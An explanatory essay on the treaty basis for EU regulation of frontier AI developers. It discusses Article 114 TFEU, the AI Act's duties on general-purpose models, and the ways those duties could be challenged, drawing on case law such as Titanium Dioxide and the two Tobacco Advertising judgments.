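# The legal basis for regulating frontier AI in the European Union, its member states and other federal systems

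## What is a legal basis, and why does a law on frontier AI need one?

A legal basis is the treaty article that gives the European Union (EU) the power to adopt a given law and sets the procedure for adopting it. A national parliament such as Denmark's can legislate on any subject its constitution does not exclude, but the EU can legislate only where its 27 member states have given it the power by treaty. Every EU law must therefore rest on at least one article of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) or the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). If a law rests on the wrong article, the EU's Court of Justice can annul it, which means declaring all or part of it void.

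Neither treaty mentions artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, Marusvić explains that the drafters did not foresee the technology when the treaties were written and conferred no express power over it. EU legislators have instead relied mainly on Article 114 TFEU, which concerns the internal market, where goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states.

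Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classifies their most powerful models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps.

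### Conferral and the kinds of competence

Competence means the power to legislate on a subject. Under the principle of conferral in Article 5 TEU (European Union, 2020), the EU may act only within the competences that the member states have conferred on it, and all others stay with the states. Article 3 sets the EU's general aims, including peace, the well-being of its peoples and scientific and technological advance, but the EU may pursue them only within the competences it already has. Under Article 6, the Charter of Fundamental Rights does not extend those competences either. An argument that the EU may regulate advanced AI because it endangers safety or rights is therefore incomplete unless it also identifies a treaty article that gives the EU the power to do so.

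The Court enforces these limits. Denmark asked it to annul an entire 2022 directive on adequate minimum wages because Article 153 TFEU, which lets the EU legislate on working conditions, excludes pay and the right of association. In November 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-19/23* (2025) upheld most of the directive but annulled a list of criteria that states had to use in setting statutory minimum wages, and a rule against lowering wages that rise automatically with an index. The official notice, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-19/23* (2025), places the limit at "direct interference" by EU law in the determination of pay.

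Articles 2 to 6 of the consolidated TFEU (European Union, 2020) sort competences into three main kinds: exclusive, shared and supporting. Research is a special case of shared competence.

| Competence | Who may legislate | Subjects that bear on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive (Article 3) | Only the EU, unless it empowers the states or they are implementing EU acts | Trade with non-EU countries (the common commercial policy) |
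| Shared (Article 4) | Both, but the states only to the extent that the EU has not acted | Internal market; common safety concerns in public health |
| Shared, with states' powers intact (Article 4(3)) | Both; EU action never stops the states from acting | Research and technological development |
| Supporting (Article 6) | The states; the EU may support, coordinate or supplement what they do, but may not harmonise their laws | Industry; protection and improvement of human health |

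Most proposals for regulating AI developers involve harmonisation, which means replacing differing national rules with a common EU rule. If the EU framed a binding safety rule purely as industrial policy, it could not use the rule to harmonise national law. If it treated the training of models purely as research, every state could go on regulating training as it liked, even after the EU had acted. Under the internal market heading, the EU can harmonise, and the states then lose power over whatever it has covered, which is called pre-emption. Public health is split between two rows of the table, and only the narrower part, common safety concerns, is a shared competence.

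None of these headings is a legal basis. Article 2(6) TFEU leaves the scope of each power to the more detailed articles on each area, which is why lawyers argue about Article 114 and not about the words "internal market" in Article 4. Article 114 is unusual because it is tied to a purpose, the working of the market, rather than a subject. Marusvić calls it a functional competence and notes the standing complaint that it invites "competence creep". Similarly, *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by Kaminski and Selbst, compares the growth of this power to the way the US federal government expanded its authority through the constitutional power over interstate commerce.

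### How the EU adopts a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments sit, amend and adopt them. The separate European Council, which brings together the heads of state or government, sets the EU's political direction and does not normally take part in legislation. The Court of Justice interprets and can annul EU laws.

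Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council must both agree on the text. Negotiators from all three usually settle the text in informal meetings called trilogues before the Parliament and the Council formally adopt it. The AI Act took this route, and its drafting took three years, according to Kaminski and Selbst.

In the ordinary procedure the Council normally decides by qualified majority: 55% of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A government can therefore lose the vote and still have to apply the law. Other treaty articles require unanimity, which gives each government a veto. Some also limit the Parliament to consultation, so the Council must ask for its opinion but need not follow it. The choice of article therefore determines who can stop the law, and the institutions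 have disputed that choice for decades.

Member states and EU institutions can take such a dispute directly to the Court of Justice in an action for annulment. Individuals and companies can do so only under certain conditions. More often they bring a case in a national court, which can refer the question of EU law to the Court of Justice. If the Court annuls an act, the institution responsible has to fill the resulting gap in the law.

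### Subsidiarity and proportionality

The principle of conferral determines whether the EU has a power, and two further principles in Article 5 TEU govern how it uses that power. Under subsidiarity, the EU may act outside its exclusive competences only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective and the EU can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. Under proportionality, the content and form of EU action must not go beyond what is necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives.

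Subsidiarity is fairly easy to show for frontier AI, because a developer that releases a model online in one member state can reach users in all of them at once. Proportionality is harder to show for strict measures such as a licence requirement, because opponents can always ask whether a duty to test and report would have been enough.

National parliaments check whether a draft EU law respects subsidiarity before it passes. According to the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity*, each parliament has eight weeks from receiving a draft to send a reasoned opinion, which states why it thinks the draft breaches the principle. Each parliament has two votes, one per chamber if it has two chambers, for a total of 54.

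- If the objections reach one third of the votes (one quarter for police cooperation and judicial cooperation in criminal matters), the institution behind the draft must review it. This is the "yellow card". The institution may then keep, amend or withdraw the draft, with reasons.
- If they reach a simple majority under the ordinary legislative procedure and the Commission keeps its proposal anyway, the question goes to the Parliament and the Council. Either can reject the proposal on subsidiarity grounds: the Council with 55% of its members, the Parliament with a majority of votes cast. This is the "orange card".

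The procedure has had little effect. The same European Parliament paper counts three yellow cards and no orange card. The Commission withdrew one of the three proposals, a 2012 draft regulation on the right to strike and other collective action, while denying that the draft breached subsidiarity. It kept the other two, on a European Public Prosecutor's Office (2013) and on workers posted abroad (2016). National parliaments also rarely object. In 2024, a quiet year between two terms of office, they sent the Commission 252 opinions, only 14 of which were reasoned opinions.

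According to a 2021 working paper that the European Parliament cites, the Court has never struck down a measure for breaching subsidiarity. It asks whether the legislature was entitled to conclude, on the basis of a detailed statement, that EU action would work better, and it gives the legislature wide discretion.

A pending case could tighten that standard. In August 2024 the French National Assembly, on the initiative of 60 of its 577 deputies, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the EU's regulation on asylum and migration management. It was the first national parliament to seek annulment on subsidiarity grounds. In the latest known step, on 4 June 2026, Advocate General Ćapeta advised the judges to dismiss the action. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who gives a reasoned, non-binding opinion before the judges rule. The Court's *Advocate General’s Opinion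 in Case C-553/24* (2026) nevertheless contains two points that would matter for an AI law. She considers harmonisation a tool and not a goal, so the institutions must give specific, non-formulaic reasons for acting at EU level. She also considers that a national parliament using this route may complain only about subsidiarity. If the judges agree, a parliament that thinks the EU has no power over AI training at all could not raise that objection by this route, and its government would have to bring an ordinary action for annulment.

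### How the Court tests the choice of article

The Court requires the choice of legal basis to rest on "objective factors which are amenable to judicial review", above all the aim and content of the measure, so legislators cannot settle the matter by declaring a basis. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, are evidence of its aim, but the judges also look at what the binding articles require people to do.

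Many laws have more than one aim. If one is the main aim and the others are incidental, the law is based on the single article that fits the main aim. If the aims are inseparable and none is secondary to another, the law must be based on all the matching articles, provided that their procedures are compatible. Omitting one can lead a court to annul the law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2006) concerned the EU's approval of the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on international trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides. The Council had based its decision on the environment article alone, and the judges annulled the decision because the trade article was also required.

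The leading case on incompatible procedures is *Titanium Dioxide*. In 1989 the Council adopted a directive on the polluting waste from the manufacture of titanium dioxide, a white pigment. The directive banned the discharge of some kinds of waste and set maximum values for harmful substances in others. Its first article gave its purposes as reducing and eventually eliminating the pollution, and improving the conditions of competition in the industry.

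The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Commission/Council, Case C-300/89* (1991) recounts that the Commission had proposed the directive under Article 100a, the market article of the treaty then in force. That article led to the cooperation procedure, a forerunner of today's ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Council could act by qualified majority if it accepted the Parliament's amendments as the Commission had taken them up. The Council switched to Article 130s, the environment article, which required unanimity and only consultation of the Parliament. The Council went ahead despite the Parliament's objection, and the Commission sued with the Parliament's support. The Commission argued that the directive's "centre of gravity" was fair competition, and the Council that it was the elimination of pollution.

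The judges accepted neither account. They found that the directive concerned both matters "indissociably", because a rule on treating waste reduces pollution and, since treatment costs money, also evens out production costs between countries. Such a directive would ordinarily have needed both articles as its basis. Here it could rest on only one, because using both would have required the Council to act unanimously in every case. That would have emptied the cooperation procedure of its substance and weakened the Parliament's part in lawmaking, which the Court described as an expression of a fundamental democratic principle.

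The Court chose the market article for three reasons. The treaty made environmental protection a component of all Community policies, so a measure did not belong under the environment article merely because it pursued environmental aims. National environmental rules burden the companies they apply to, and differences between those rules can distort competition, so harmonising them serves the internal market. The market article also required the Commission to start from a high level of environmental protection in its proposals, which showed that legislators could pursue environmental goals through it.

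The judges annulled the directive on 11 June 1991 because it had the wrong legal basis, although the Council had adopted it unanimously. According to IEEP's *Titanium dioxide* (2022), the Commission made a new proposal that October, and a replacement directive based on the market article appeared in the EU's Official Journal at the end of December 1992, about eighteen months after the annulment.

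Articles 100a and 130s are now Articles 114 and 192 TFEU. Both normally lead to the ordinary legislative procedure, so the conflict between them has largely disappeared. The reasoning still applies wherever one of two candidate articles requires unanimity or limits the Parliament's role. It also supports regulating AI under Article 114, the internal market article, because a rule that genuinely aims at safety can still be based on that article if differing national safety rules would distort competition between developers.

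### Five measures for frontier AI developers

Whether the EU has a legal basis for "regulating frontier AI" depends on what the rule would require. Five measures cover most of what governments could impose on these companies:

1. **Testing and reporting duties.** A developer must test its models for dangerous capabilities and report the results, and any serious incidents, to a public authority.
2. **A licence.** A developer must obtain permission before it trains or releases a model.
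3. **A training limit.** The law sets a ceiling on the compute or capability of a model in training, or halts training for a time.
4. **An emergency order.** An authority orders a developer to stop training or running a model, or to withdraw one that customers already use.
5. **Criminal penalties.** Prosecutors can charge a company or its managers with an offence, with punishments that may include prison.

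Testing and reporting duties are most like the titanium directive, since they add to the cost of making a product but leave it on the market. A training limit is much less like it. The directive's bans applied to waste, so factories could keep making and selling the pigment, whereas a training limit would prevent some models from existing. Legislation may be too slow for an emergency order, since the AI Act took three years to pass. Criminal penalties may need a separate treaty article as their legal basis.

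If a single law combined several of these measures, the Court would look for the law's main aim. It could also annul only the provisions that the chosen article cannot support, as it did with the law on minimum wages.

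## What does the AI Act rest on, and can that still be challenged?

The AI Act already imposes testing and reporting duties, one of the five measures, on frontier AI developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) cites Articles 16 and 114 TFEU in its opening words. Article 16 lets the EU make rules on the protection of personal data, and Article 114 covers the internal market.

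In Recital 3, the legislators justify using Article 114 on the grounds that AI systems move easily across borders, some member states had already explored national rules, and diverging rules could fragment the market and leave companies unsure of the law. They rely on Article 16 only for the Act's restrictions on three uses of AI in law enforcement: identifying people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, assessing the risk that an individual will offend, and categorising people by biometric data.

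None of those restrictions concerns developers of general-purpose models, so the duties on developers rest on Article 114 alone. Every provider of such a model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also document the model and inform the companies that build on it, unless the model is free and open-source and has no systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. If Article 114 cannot support these duties, Article 16 cannot either. The special arrangements for Denmark and Ireland concern the police rules and do not affect the duties on developers.

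### The police article that the Council's lawyers rejected

In September 2022 the Council Legal Service, which advises the national governments in the Council, issued an opinion on whether the Act also needed Article 87 TFEU, on police cooperation, as a legal basis. *Council Legal Service says police cooperation legal basis "is not justified"*, from the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, reports the opinion. Statewatch describes Article 87 as one of the proposal's legal bases, but the Commission's April 2021 text cited only Articles 16 and 114.

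The lawyers advised against Article 87 because the proposal was not meant to regulate the police, even though police forces might develop or use AI systems. It set up a product safety framework, with four categories of risk, conditions for entering the market and a CE mark, the label that shows a product meets EU requirements. It did not organise the exchange of police information or create common investigative techniques, which are the subjects of Article 87. They concluded that Article 114 was the only appropriate basis for the rules on high-risk systems, including those used by police or courts.

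They reached a different result on biometrics, where the aim of protecting personal data was inextricably linked to the market aim and neither was secondary. The Act therefore needed both Article 16 and Article 114. Both articles lead to the ordinary legislative procedure, so combining them did not raise the difficulty in *Titanium Dioxide*.

The opinion does not bind the Court, and it offers less support for the duties on model developers than for the rest of the Act. The lawyers wrote it before negotiators had drafted the chapter on general-purpose models. They relied on the CE mark and on the absence of any public security aim, but general-purpose models need no CE mark, and the final Act defines systemic risk partly by effects on public security. Anyone defending the model chapter therefore has to explain its connection to the market afresh. Article 87 would still be the wrong basis,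 because a company that tests its own model is not engaged in police cooperation.

### How the rules on models entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI systems mainly by their intended use, such as screening job applicants. It contained no duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, according to the chronology at europeansources.info.

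The Council of the European Union wanted rules for general-purpose AI *systems* that might end up in high-risk uses, and left the Commission to adjust the details later. The Parliament wanted to regulate "foundation models" before anyone built them into a system, and to write the requirements into the law itself. Spain, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed a merged text on 28 November 2023 in the Council's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023).

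The Spanish draft presumed that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, and that it had a significant impact on the internal market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The draft also listed national security among the interests that a systemic risk might threaten, although the treaties leave national security to the member states.

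Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December, eleven days after the date of the draft. The final Act lowered the compute threshold tenfold, to 10^25, and replaced "national security" in the definition of systemic risk with "public security". It moved the business-user figure to an annex of criteria that the Commission considers when deciding whether to put a model in the strictest category. A model can therefore enter that category on training compute alone, however few European businesses use it. The chapter is still linked to the market, because it applies to models that a provider places on the EU market and excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before that point.

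The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. It appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August.

### Do the official reasons cover the model chapter?

Article 296 TFEU requires legislators to state the reasons for an EU law. For a general measure, the Court usually accepts a description of the overall situation and the main objectives, so it would probably not annul the chapter over poorly drafted recitals. The reasons still matter as evidence that the chapter serves the internal market.

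Recital 3 dates from the 2021 proposal and is about AI systems, not models. Among the recitals on models, recital 101 contains the most market-related argument, which is that other companies build products on these models and need to understand them to comply with their own obligations. This is a good reason for the documentation duties. A company that sells AI software for screening job applicants can hardly show that its product meets EU requirements if it knows nothing about the model inside.

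The argument is weaker for the extra duties on models with systemic risk. Recital 110 justifies these duties by citing dangers such as easier access to chemical or biological weapons, loss of human control and models that copy themselves. These are public safety concerns, and they relate to the market only if member states worried about the same dangers would otherwise have passed conflicting laws. That is plausible, and the Court allows legislation to prevent likely future differences between national laws, but the recitals on models do not name any member state that was preparing such a law.

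The Commission published its impact assessment with the 2021 proposal, before anyone had proposed the duties in the chapter on general-purpose AI models, so the assessment could not cover their costs and benefits. Under a 2016 agreement between the institutions, the Parliament and the Council assess the impact of their own substantial amendments when they consider this appropriate and necessary. Neither is known to have published an assessment of the final chapter.

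Two rulings suggest that the lack of an impact assessment would not be enough to invalidate the chapter. In *Afton Chemical* (2010), a manufacturer challenged limits on a metallic fuel additive, arguing that the Commission's impact assessment did not support them. The Court replied that the assessment did not bind the Parliament or the Council. In a 2019 case that the Czech Republic brought against a firearms directive, the Court held that legislators may in some circumstances do without an assessment if they have enough other information to judge proportionality. A challenger could therefore use the missing assessment to argue that the duties go further than necessary, but would also need evidence that the burdens are excessive.

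### The 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first major revision of the Act, delayed and simplified parts of it. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), dates from 8 July 2026 and cites only Article 114. The resolution by which the Parliament took its position on 16 June, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026), also cites only that article.

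The European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), describes this choice as "in line with the original legal basis" of the laws it amends. That is only partly accurate, because the AI Act also cites Article 16, and the civil aviation regulation that the Omnibus amends rests on the treaty's transport provisions.

The Omnibus could be challenged for omitting Article 16, because it lets more companies process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias in AI. The likely answer is that this permission is incidental to a law about the AI market. Even if the Court disagreed, it might leave the regulation in force. In 2002 it found that a tobacco directive had cited one article too many, but treated this as a purely formal defect because it had not affected the procedure. Adding Article 16 to the Omnibus would not have changed the voting rule or the Parliament's role either.

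The EU gave less justification for amending the AI Act than for the original Act. On subsidiarity, the European Commission wrote only that the EU had to amend the Act because the EU had adopted it. The Commission carried out no impact assessment, saying the changes were technical. Yet the final regulation also bans certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, a measure absent from the Commission's summary of its proposal. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union justified the ban mainly as a way to protect women and children. They also aimed to clarify companies' obligations, but they cited no conflicting national laws in the recitals on the ban.

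As they did with the model chapter in 2023, legislators based a significant new rule on Article 114 without first assessing its effects. This practice will become riskier if the judges adopt Advocate General Ćapeta's stricter view of the reasons the institutions must give.

### Who can still challenge the Act?

There is no known court challenge to the legal basis of the AI Act or the Omnibus. In principle there are four ways to bring one. Two remain open, and both depend on a dispute about how the Act applies.

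| Route | Who can use it | Time limit | Result if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action for annulment (Article 263 TFEU) | Member states and the main EU institutions; companies under strict conditions | Two months | The Court declares the act void |
| Subsidiarity action (Protocol No 2 to the treaties) | A national parliament or chamber, through its government | Two months | The Court declares the act void |
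| Plea of illegality (Article 277 TFEU) | A party to a case already before the EU courts | None for the plea; two months to contest the underlying decision | The Court disapplies the act in that case |
| Reference from a national court (Article 267 TFEU) | A party to a national case, if the judge agrees to refer | None | The Court declares the act invalid |

A member state can bring a direct action against an EU law without showing that the law harms it. It may argue that the EU lacked competence, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed the treaties or misused its powers. It must sue within two months of the law's publication, plus a short extension under the Court's rules. That period ended in early October 2024 for the AI Act and in October 2026 for the Omnibus. An amendment reopens the time limit only for the provisions it changes and for unamended provisions that form a whole with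 them, so the Omnibus did not expose the entire Act to a new challenge.

A company that challenges a legislative act directly must also show that the act concerns it directly and individually. Since *Plaumann* (1963), the Court has read "individually" to mean that the act affects the applicant through characteristics or circumstances that set it apart from everyone else. Only a few companies train models using more than 10^25 operations, but any other company can join them by training a large enough model. An action by OpenAI or Anthropic against the Act itself would therefore probably have failed, even if brought within the time limit.

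National parliaments may also have only limited grounds for a challenge. The French National Assembly is contesting a mechanism that obliges member states to help those under migratory pressure, including by taking in asylum applicants. It asked the Court to annul the whole regulation or, failing that, the part on solidarity. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Assembly made five claims and Ćapeta considered only one admissible, the claim that member states could have managed a mass influx of applicants better than the EU. She would exclude the rest, including the complaints about the mechanism's financial consequences and the usefulness of relocation. In August 2026, eucrim's page *Case C-553/24* listed the application and the opinion but no judgment, and no later step has come to light.

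The most realistic challenge to the model chapter would begin with a Commission decision to fine a model provider. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider could contest the fine within two months before the General Court, the EU's lower court. It could enter a plea of illegality, arguing that the fine is unlawful because Article 114 never gave the EU power to impose the underlying duty. It could do this even though the deadline for challenging the Act itself has passed.

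If the plea succeeded, the court would disapply the provision in that case and annul the fine. The provision would formally remain in force, but the Commission could hardly keep fining other developers under it.

Amazon has tried this route under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission designated its online shop a "very large online platform", which brings extra duties. Amazon challenged the designation, arguing that the rule behind it violated the company's fundamental rights. In the latest known step, the General Court dismissed the action on the merits in November 2025, but the case shows that a company can sue without waiting for a fine. A developer could make a similar argument as soon as the Commission designated its model as one with systemic risk. It would have to sue before the deadline, because a company that clearly could have challenged a decision in time but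 didn't cannot normally attack it later in a national court.

**References from national courts.** National courts may uphold an EU act but may not declare it invalid. The Court of Justice set this rule in *Foto-Frost* (1987), a customs case. It reasoned that EU law would stop being uniform if national courts could strike down EU acts, and that it was better placed to judge because the EU institutions can defend their acts before it. A national judge who doubts the validity of an EU act must therefore refer the question to the Court. In urgent cases, the judge may suspend national measures that implement the act until the Court rules.

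Such a reference is less likely to involve frontier developers than users of AI systems, because the Commission enforces the model rules through its AI Office and companies contest Commission decisions in the EU courts. A national case could still arise between private parties. For example, if a software company sued a developer for withholding documentation that the Act requires, the developer could argue that the requirement is invalid. A ruling of invalidity would formally be addressed to the court that asked, but every other national court could rely on it.

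### What would be left after a successful challenge?

The Court can annul one part of a law if it can separate that part from the rest without changing the law's substance.

The minimum wage judgment shows how much can depend on this. In January 2025, Advocate General Emiliou advised the judges to annul the whole directive, as Denmark wanted with Sweden's support. The judges instead annulled only the wage-setting criteria and the rule on indexed wages. They kept the duty to promote collective bargaining and the general framework for statutory minimum wages.

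The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models would be easy to separate from the rest of the Act. It has its own definitions, duties and enforcement system, and the 2021 proposal was complete without it. If a developer persuaded the Court that Article 114 cannot support the systemic-risk duties, the Court would probably strike down those duties but leave the rules on high-risk systems and banned practices in place.

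Article 264 TFEU also allows the Court to keep the effects of an annulled act in place. It did so in 2014 with a directive that helped national authorities trace foreign drivers who commit traffic offences. Legislators had based the directive on Article 87, which covers police cooperation. The Court held that the directive's main aim was road safety, so it belonged under the transport article. Immediate annulment would have set back road safety, so the Court kept the directive's effects in force for up to twelve months while the EU adopted a replacement.

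This option works well if the EU has the necessary power but cited the wrong article. It helps much less if no treaty article can support the rule, because legislators then have no other article to cite. If a court ruled that Article 114 does not cover safety duties on developers, the option's usefulness would depend on whether another article does.

### When a national court claims the last word

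Under *Foto-Frost*, only the Court of Justice can strike down EU acts, but several national constitutional courts do not fully accept this. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasons that the EU's powers in Germany come from the German laws that approved the treaties. An EU act outside those powers (*ultra vires*) therefore has no democratic authority in Germany, and German public bodies must not apply it. The court will find an act *ultra vires* only if the breach is obvious and shifts power significantly from the member states to the EU, and only after the Court of Justice has had a chance to rule.

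On 5 May 2020, the German judges found for the first time that an EU act had exceeded the EU's powers. The case concerned the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), under which the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks had been buying government bonds since 2015. The claimants argued that the ECB had moved from monetary policy, its own field, into economic policy, which belongs mainly to the member states. The Court of Justice had upheld the programme in *Weiss* (2018), but the German court refused, by seven votes to one, to follow that ruling. In its view, the Court of Justice had barely examined proportionality, because it had not weighed the programme's effects on savers, house prices and public debt. The German judges argued that without that examination, nothing would stop the ECB from widening its own mandate.

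Germany's constitutional court gave the ECB three months to show that its purchase programme was proportionate, or Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part. The ECB supplied documents, the German government and parliament said they were satisfied, and in 2021 the court rejected applications to enforce its ruling further. The ruling did not interrupt the purchases.

The Court of Justice's reply is based on primacy, the rule that EU law prevails over conflicting national law, which it has applied since *Costa v ENEL* (1964). If each of 27 national courts could decide where the EU's powers end, a law might bind companies in France but not in Germany. Three days after the German ruling, the Court's press service said that only the Court of Justice can find an EU act contrary to EU law. The Commission opened infringement proceedings against Germany in June 2021 and closed them that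 December, after the German government affirmed primacy and promised to use all means at its disposal to avoid a repeat.

The German court still claims the power to review EU acts, and the government's undertaking does not bind independent judges. The Court of Justice continues to insist on the primacy of EU law, and in December 2025 it found that Poland had breached EU law because the Polish Constitutional Tribunal had rejected primacy in its rulings. In *Bukla (C-26/25)*, Matevžič (2026) presents a more recent judgment, on Hungarian immigration decisions that rely on secret security information, as further reinforcing primacy.

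The German argument has some force, since an EU court that is lenient towards EU institutions leaves the limits on the EU's conferred powers unenforced. But it would be hard to apply to the AI Act. A claimant would have to show an obvious breach, even though the Council's own lawyers endorsed Article 114 as the basis for most of the Act and the treaties link market rules with a high level of safety. The practical effect would also differ from that in the PSPP case, where the programme depended on the German central bank to buy bonds. The Commission can investigate and fine a model developer without a German regulator's help, although it would need the national authorities to collect an unpaid fine from assets in Germany.

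## How far does the power over the internal market reach?

Any court that hears a challenge to the AI Act's duties on model developers will have to decide what Article 114 TFEU permits. The article lets the Parliament and the Council harmonise national laws where the object is "the establishment and functioning of the internal market". It excludes taxation, the free movement of persons and the rights of employees, and it does not apply where another treaty article covers the matter more specifically. It does not list the products or risks it covers, so its limits come almost entirely from the Court of Justice, whose leading judgments on the article are about cigarette advertising.

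### The advertising ban that failed

In 1998 the EU adopted a directive banning nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. An earlier directive had banned tobacco advertising on television. The new one covered newspapers, magazines, posters and cinemas, as well as the branded parasols and ashtrays that cigarette companies supplied to cafés. It made a few exceptions, such as for communications within the tobacco trade and price displays in shops.

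After losing the vote in the Council, Germany asked the Court to annul the directive. It argued that the directive's real aim was to protect public health. The treaty's health article, now Article 168 TFEU, rules out harmonising national laws for that purpose, and Germany said the legislators had used the market article to get around this exclusion.

The Court annulled the whole directive on 5 October 2000 in *Tobacco Advertising I* (C-376/98). It held that the market article does not confer "a general power to regulate the internal market", because such a power would be incompatible with the principle of conferral. A measure must genuinely aim to improve the conditions for the market's establishment and functioning. The Court wrote that judicial review of the legal basis "might be rendered nugatory" if legislators needed only to point to differences between national laws and an abstract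 risk to trade or competition.

A measure can meet this test in either of two ways:

- **It removes obstacles to free movement.** Differences between national laws hinder goods or services from moving between member states, or are likely to do so, and the measure helps to remove or prevent those obstacles.
- **It removes distortions of competition.** Differences between national laws give some companies an advantage over their competitors, and the distortion is appreciable, meaning more than slight or remote.

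The advertising ban did not meet either condition across its full scope. The Court accepted that magazines cross borders and that member states were tightening their rules on tobacco advertising, so a ban limited to the press could in principle have been lawful. But banning advertisements on parasols, ashtrays and cinema screens did nothing to help trade in those products. The directive also let each state impose stricter rules and did not guarantee that magazines complying with it could circulate freely, so it did not remove obstacles even where they existed.

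The Court agreed that advertising agencies in lenient countries earned more and enjoyed economies of scale, but considered this effect on competition too remote, unlike the differences in production costs in *Titanium Dioxide*. Sponsorship was a clearer example of distorted competition, because organisers could move sports events to countries that allowed tobacco sponsorship. That might have justified banning some forms of sponsorship, but not nearly all advertising. The Court declined to annul only part of the directive, because that would have required rewriting it.

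The same judgment also contains the passage most helpful to safety legislation, in which the Court held that once a measure meets the market conditions, legislators may use Article 114 even if public health is "a decisive factor in the choices to be made". The article's requirement of a high level of protection, which the Court relied on for the environment in *Titanium Dioxide*, also covers health, safety and consumers. Legislators may therefore make a law on AI models strict because they fear biological weapons or loss of control, but the law must still address an obstacle to free movement or a distortion of competition.

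### The narrower ban that survived

The EU tried again in 2003 with a directive that banned tobacco advertising in the press, online and on radio, along with tobacco sponsorship of radio programmes and of events with cross-border effects. It left out advertising in cinemas and on posters, parasols and ashtrays. It also forbade member states to restrict the free movement of products that complied with it.

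Germany sued again, but only over the articles on the press, online services and radio. It argued that few newspapers are sold outside their own country and that a ban covering local papers had little to do with trade. In *Tobacco Advertising II* (C-380/03), decided on 12 December 2006, the Court upheld the ban. It found that national rules differed, that trade in press products was fairly large, and that the internet would increase it. It also held that Article 114 does not require a cross-border link in every situation a law covers. A ban limited to papers sold abroad would have been hard to apply because its exact limits would have been unclear.

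The judges did limit the ban by interpreting its reference to printed publications as covering newspapers, periodicals and magazines, but not the bulletins of local associations, programmes for cultural events, telephone directories or leaflets.

Since 2000, legislators had dropped the products for which no trade argument existed and had given compliant products a right to circulate. Under the ruling, an AI developer could not escape a common rule merely because all its customers were in one country. The ruling also makes it relevant whether a law guarantees free movement. Recital 1 of the AI Act provides for the free movement of AI-based goods and services and bars extra national restrictions on AI systems unless the Act authorises them. It does not mention models, but a challenger would struggle to build a case on this omission, because developers supply their models to customers across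 the EU and companies build systems on them.

### How likely must future differences be?

Legislators often want to act before member states have passed conflicting laws, and the Court allows this. In *Spain v Council* (C-350/92, 1995), it upheld a regulation that extended the protection of patented medicines. Only two member states offered such an extension at the time and a third was drafting a law, but the judges considered this enough to expect national laws to diverge. In *Tobacco Advertising I*, the Court kept the rule but specified that future obstacles must be likely and that the measure must be designed to prevent them.

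Likelihood has turned out to be a modest requirement. In *Vodafone* (C-58/08, 2010), mobile operators challenged a 2007 regulation on roaming calls, which people make or receive while travelling in another member state. The regulation capped both the wholesale price that operators charged each other and the retail price that they charged their customers. For calls made, the retail cap began at €0.49 a minute before tax. The average price had been about €1.15.

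The operators had a good argument, since hardly any national laws on retail roaming prices existed for the EU to harmonise. The Court reasoned in steps:

1. Roaming prices were high, and consumers, public authorities and the European Parliament were pressing for action.
2. National regulators could not control the wholesale prices that foreign operators charged, and they had told the Commission so.
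3. Member states could still cap retail prices under their own consumer protection laws, and the pressure made it likely that some would.
4. Different national caps on retail prices, with no control of wholesale prices, would have distorted competition between operators and disrupted the roaming market.

The EU could therefore set both caps itself. Advocate General Poiares Maduro had also advised the judges to uphold the regulation, but the argument about future national laws did not persuade him. He relied instead on the fact that very high roaming prices discourage people from using services across borders. On his reasoning, Article 114 could support a law that removes a private obstacle to cross-border activity, with less need to predict what governments would do.

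The Court accepted another kind of prediction in *Philip Morris* (C-547/14, 2016), on tobacco flavourings. The member states had joined a World Health Organization convention on tobacco control, whose guidelines on flavourings were not binding and left governments wide discretion. The judges inferred that states would probably implement the guidelines differently. By the same reasoning, an international declaration or voluntary standard on AI safety could be evidence of likely divergence, provided that governments could implement it in different ways.

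The Court still requires some evidence, and it assesses a law on the facts when the law was adopted. In *Vodafone*, it drew on the Commission's explanatory memorandum and impact assessment. Negotiators added the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models after the Commission had published those documents for the Act, so the Court would need other evidence, such as records of the negotiations.

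### When the aim is security

The case for strict duties on AI developers is largely about preventing attacks and accidents. Three disputes show how the Court treats a market law with a security purpose. The first two, on passenger data and telephone records, were decided less than three years apart and had opposite results.

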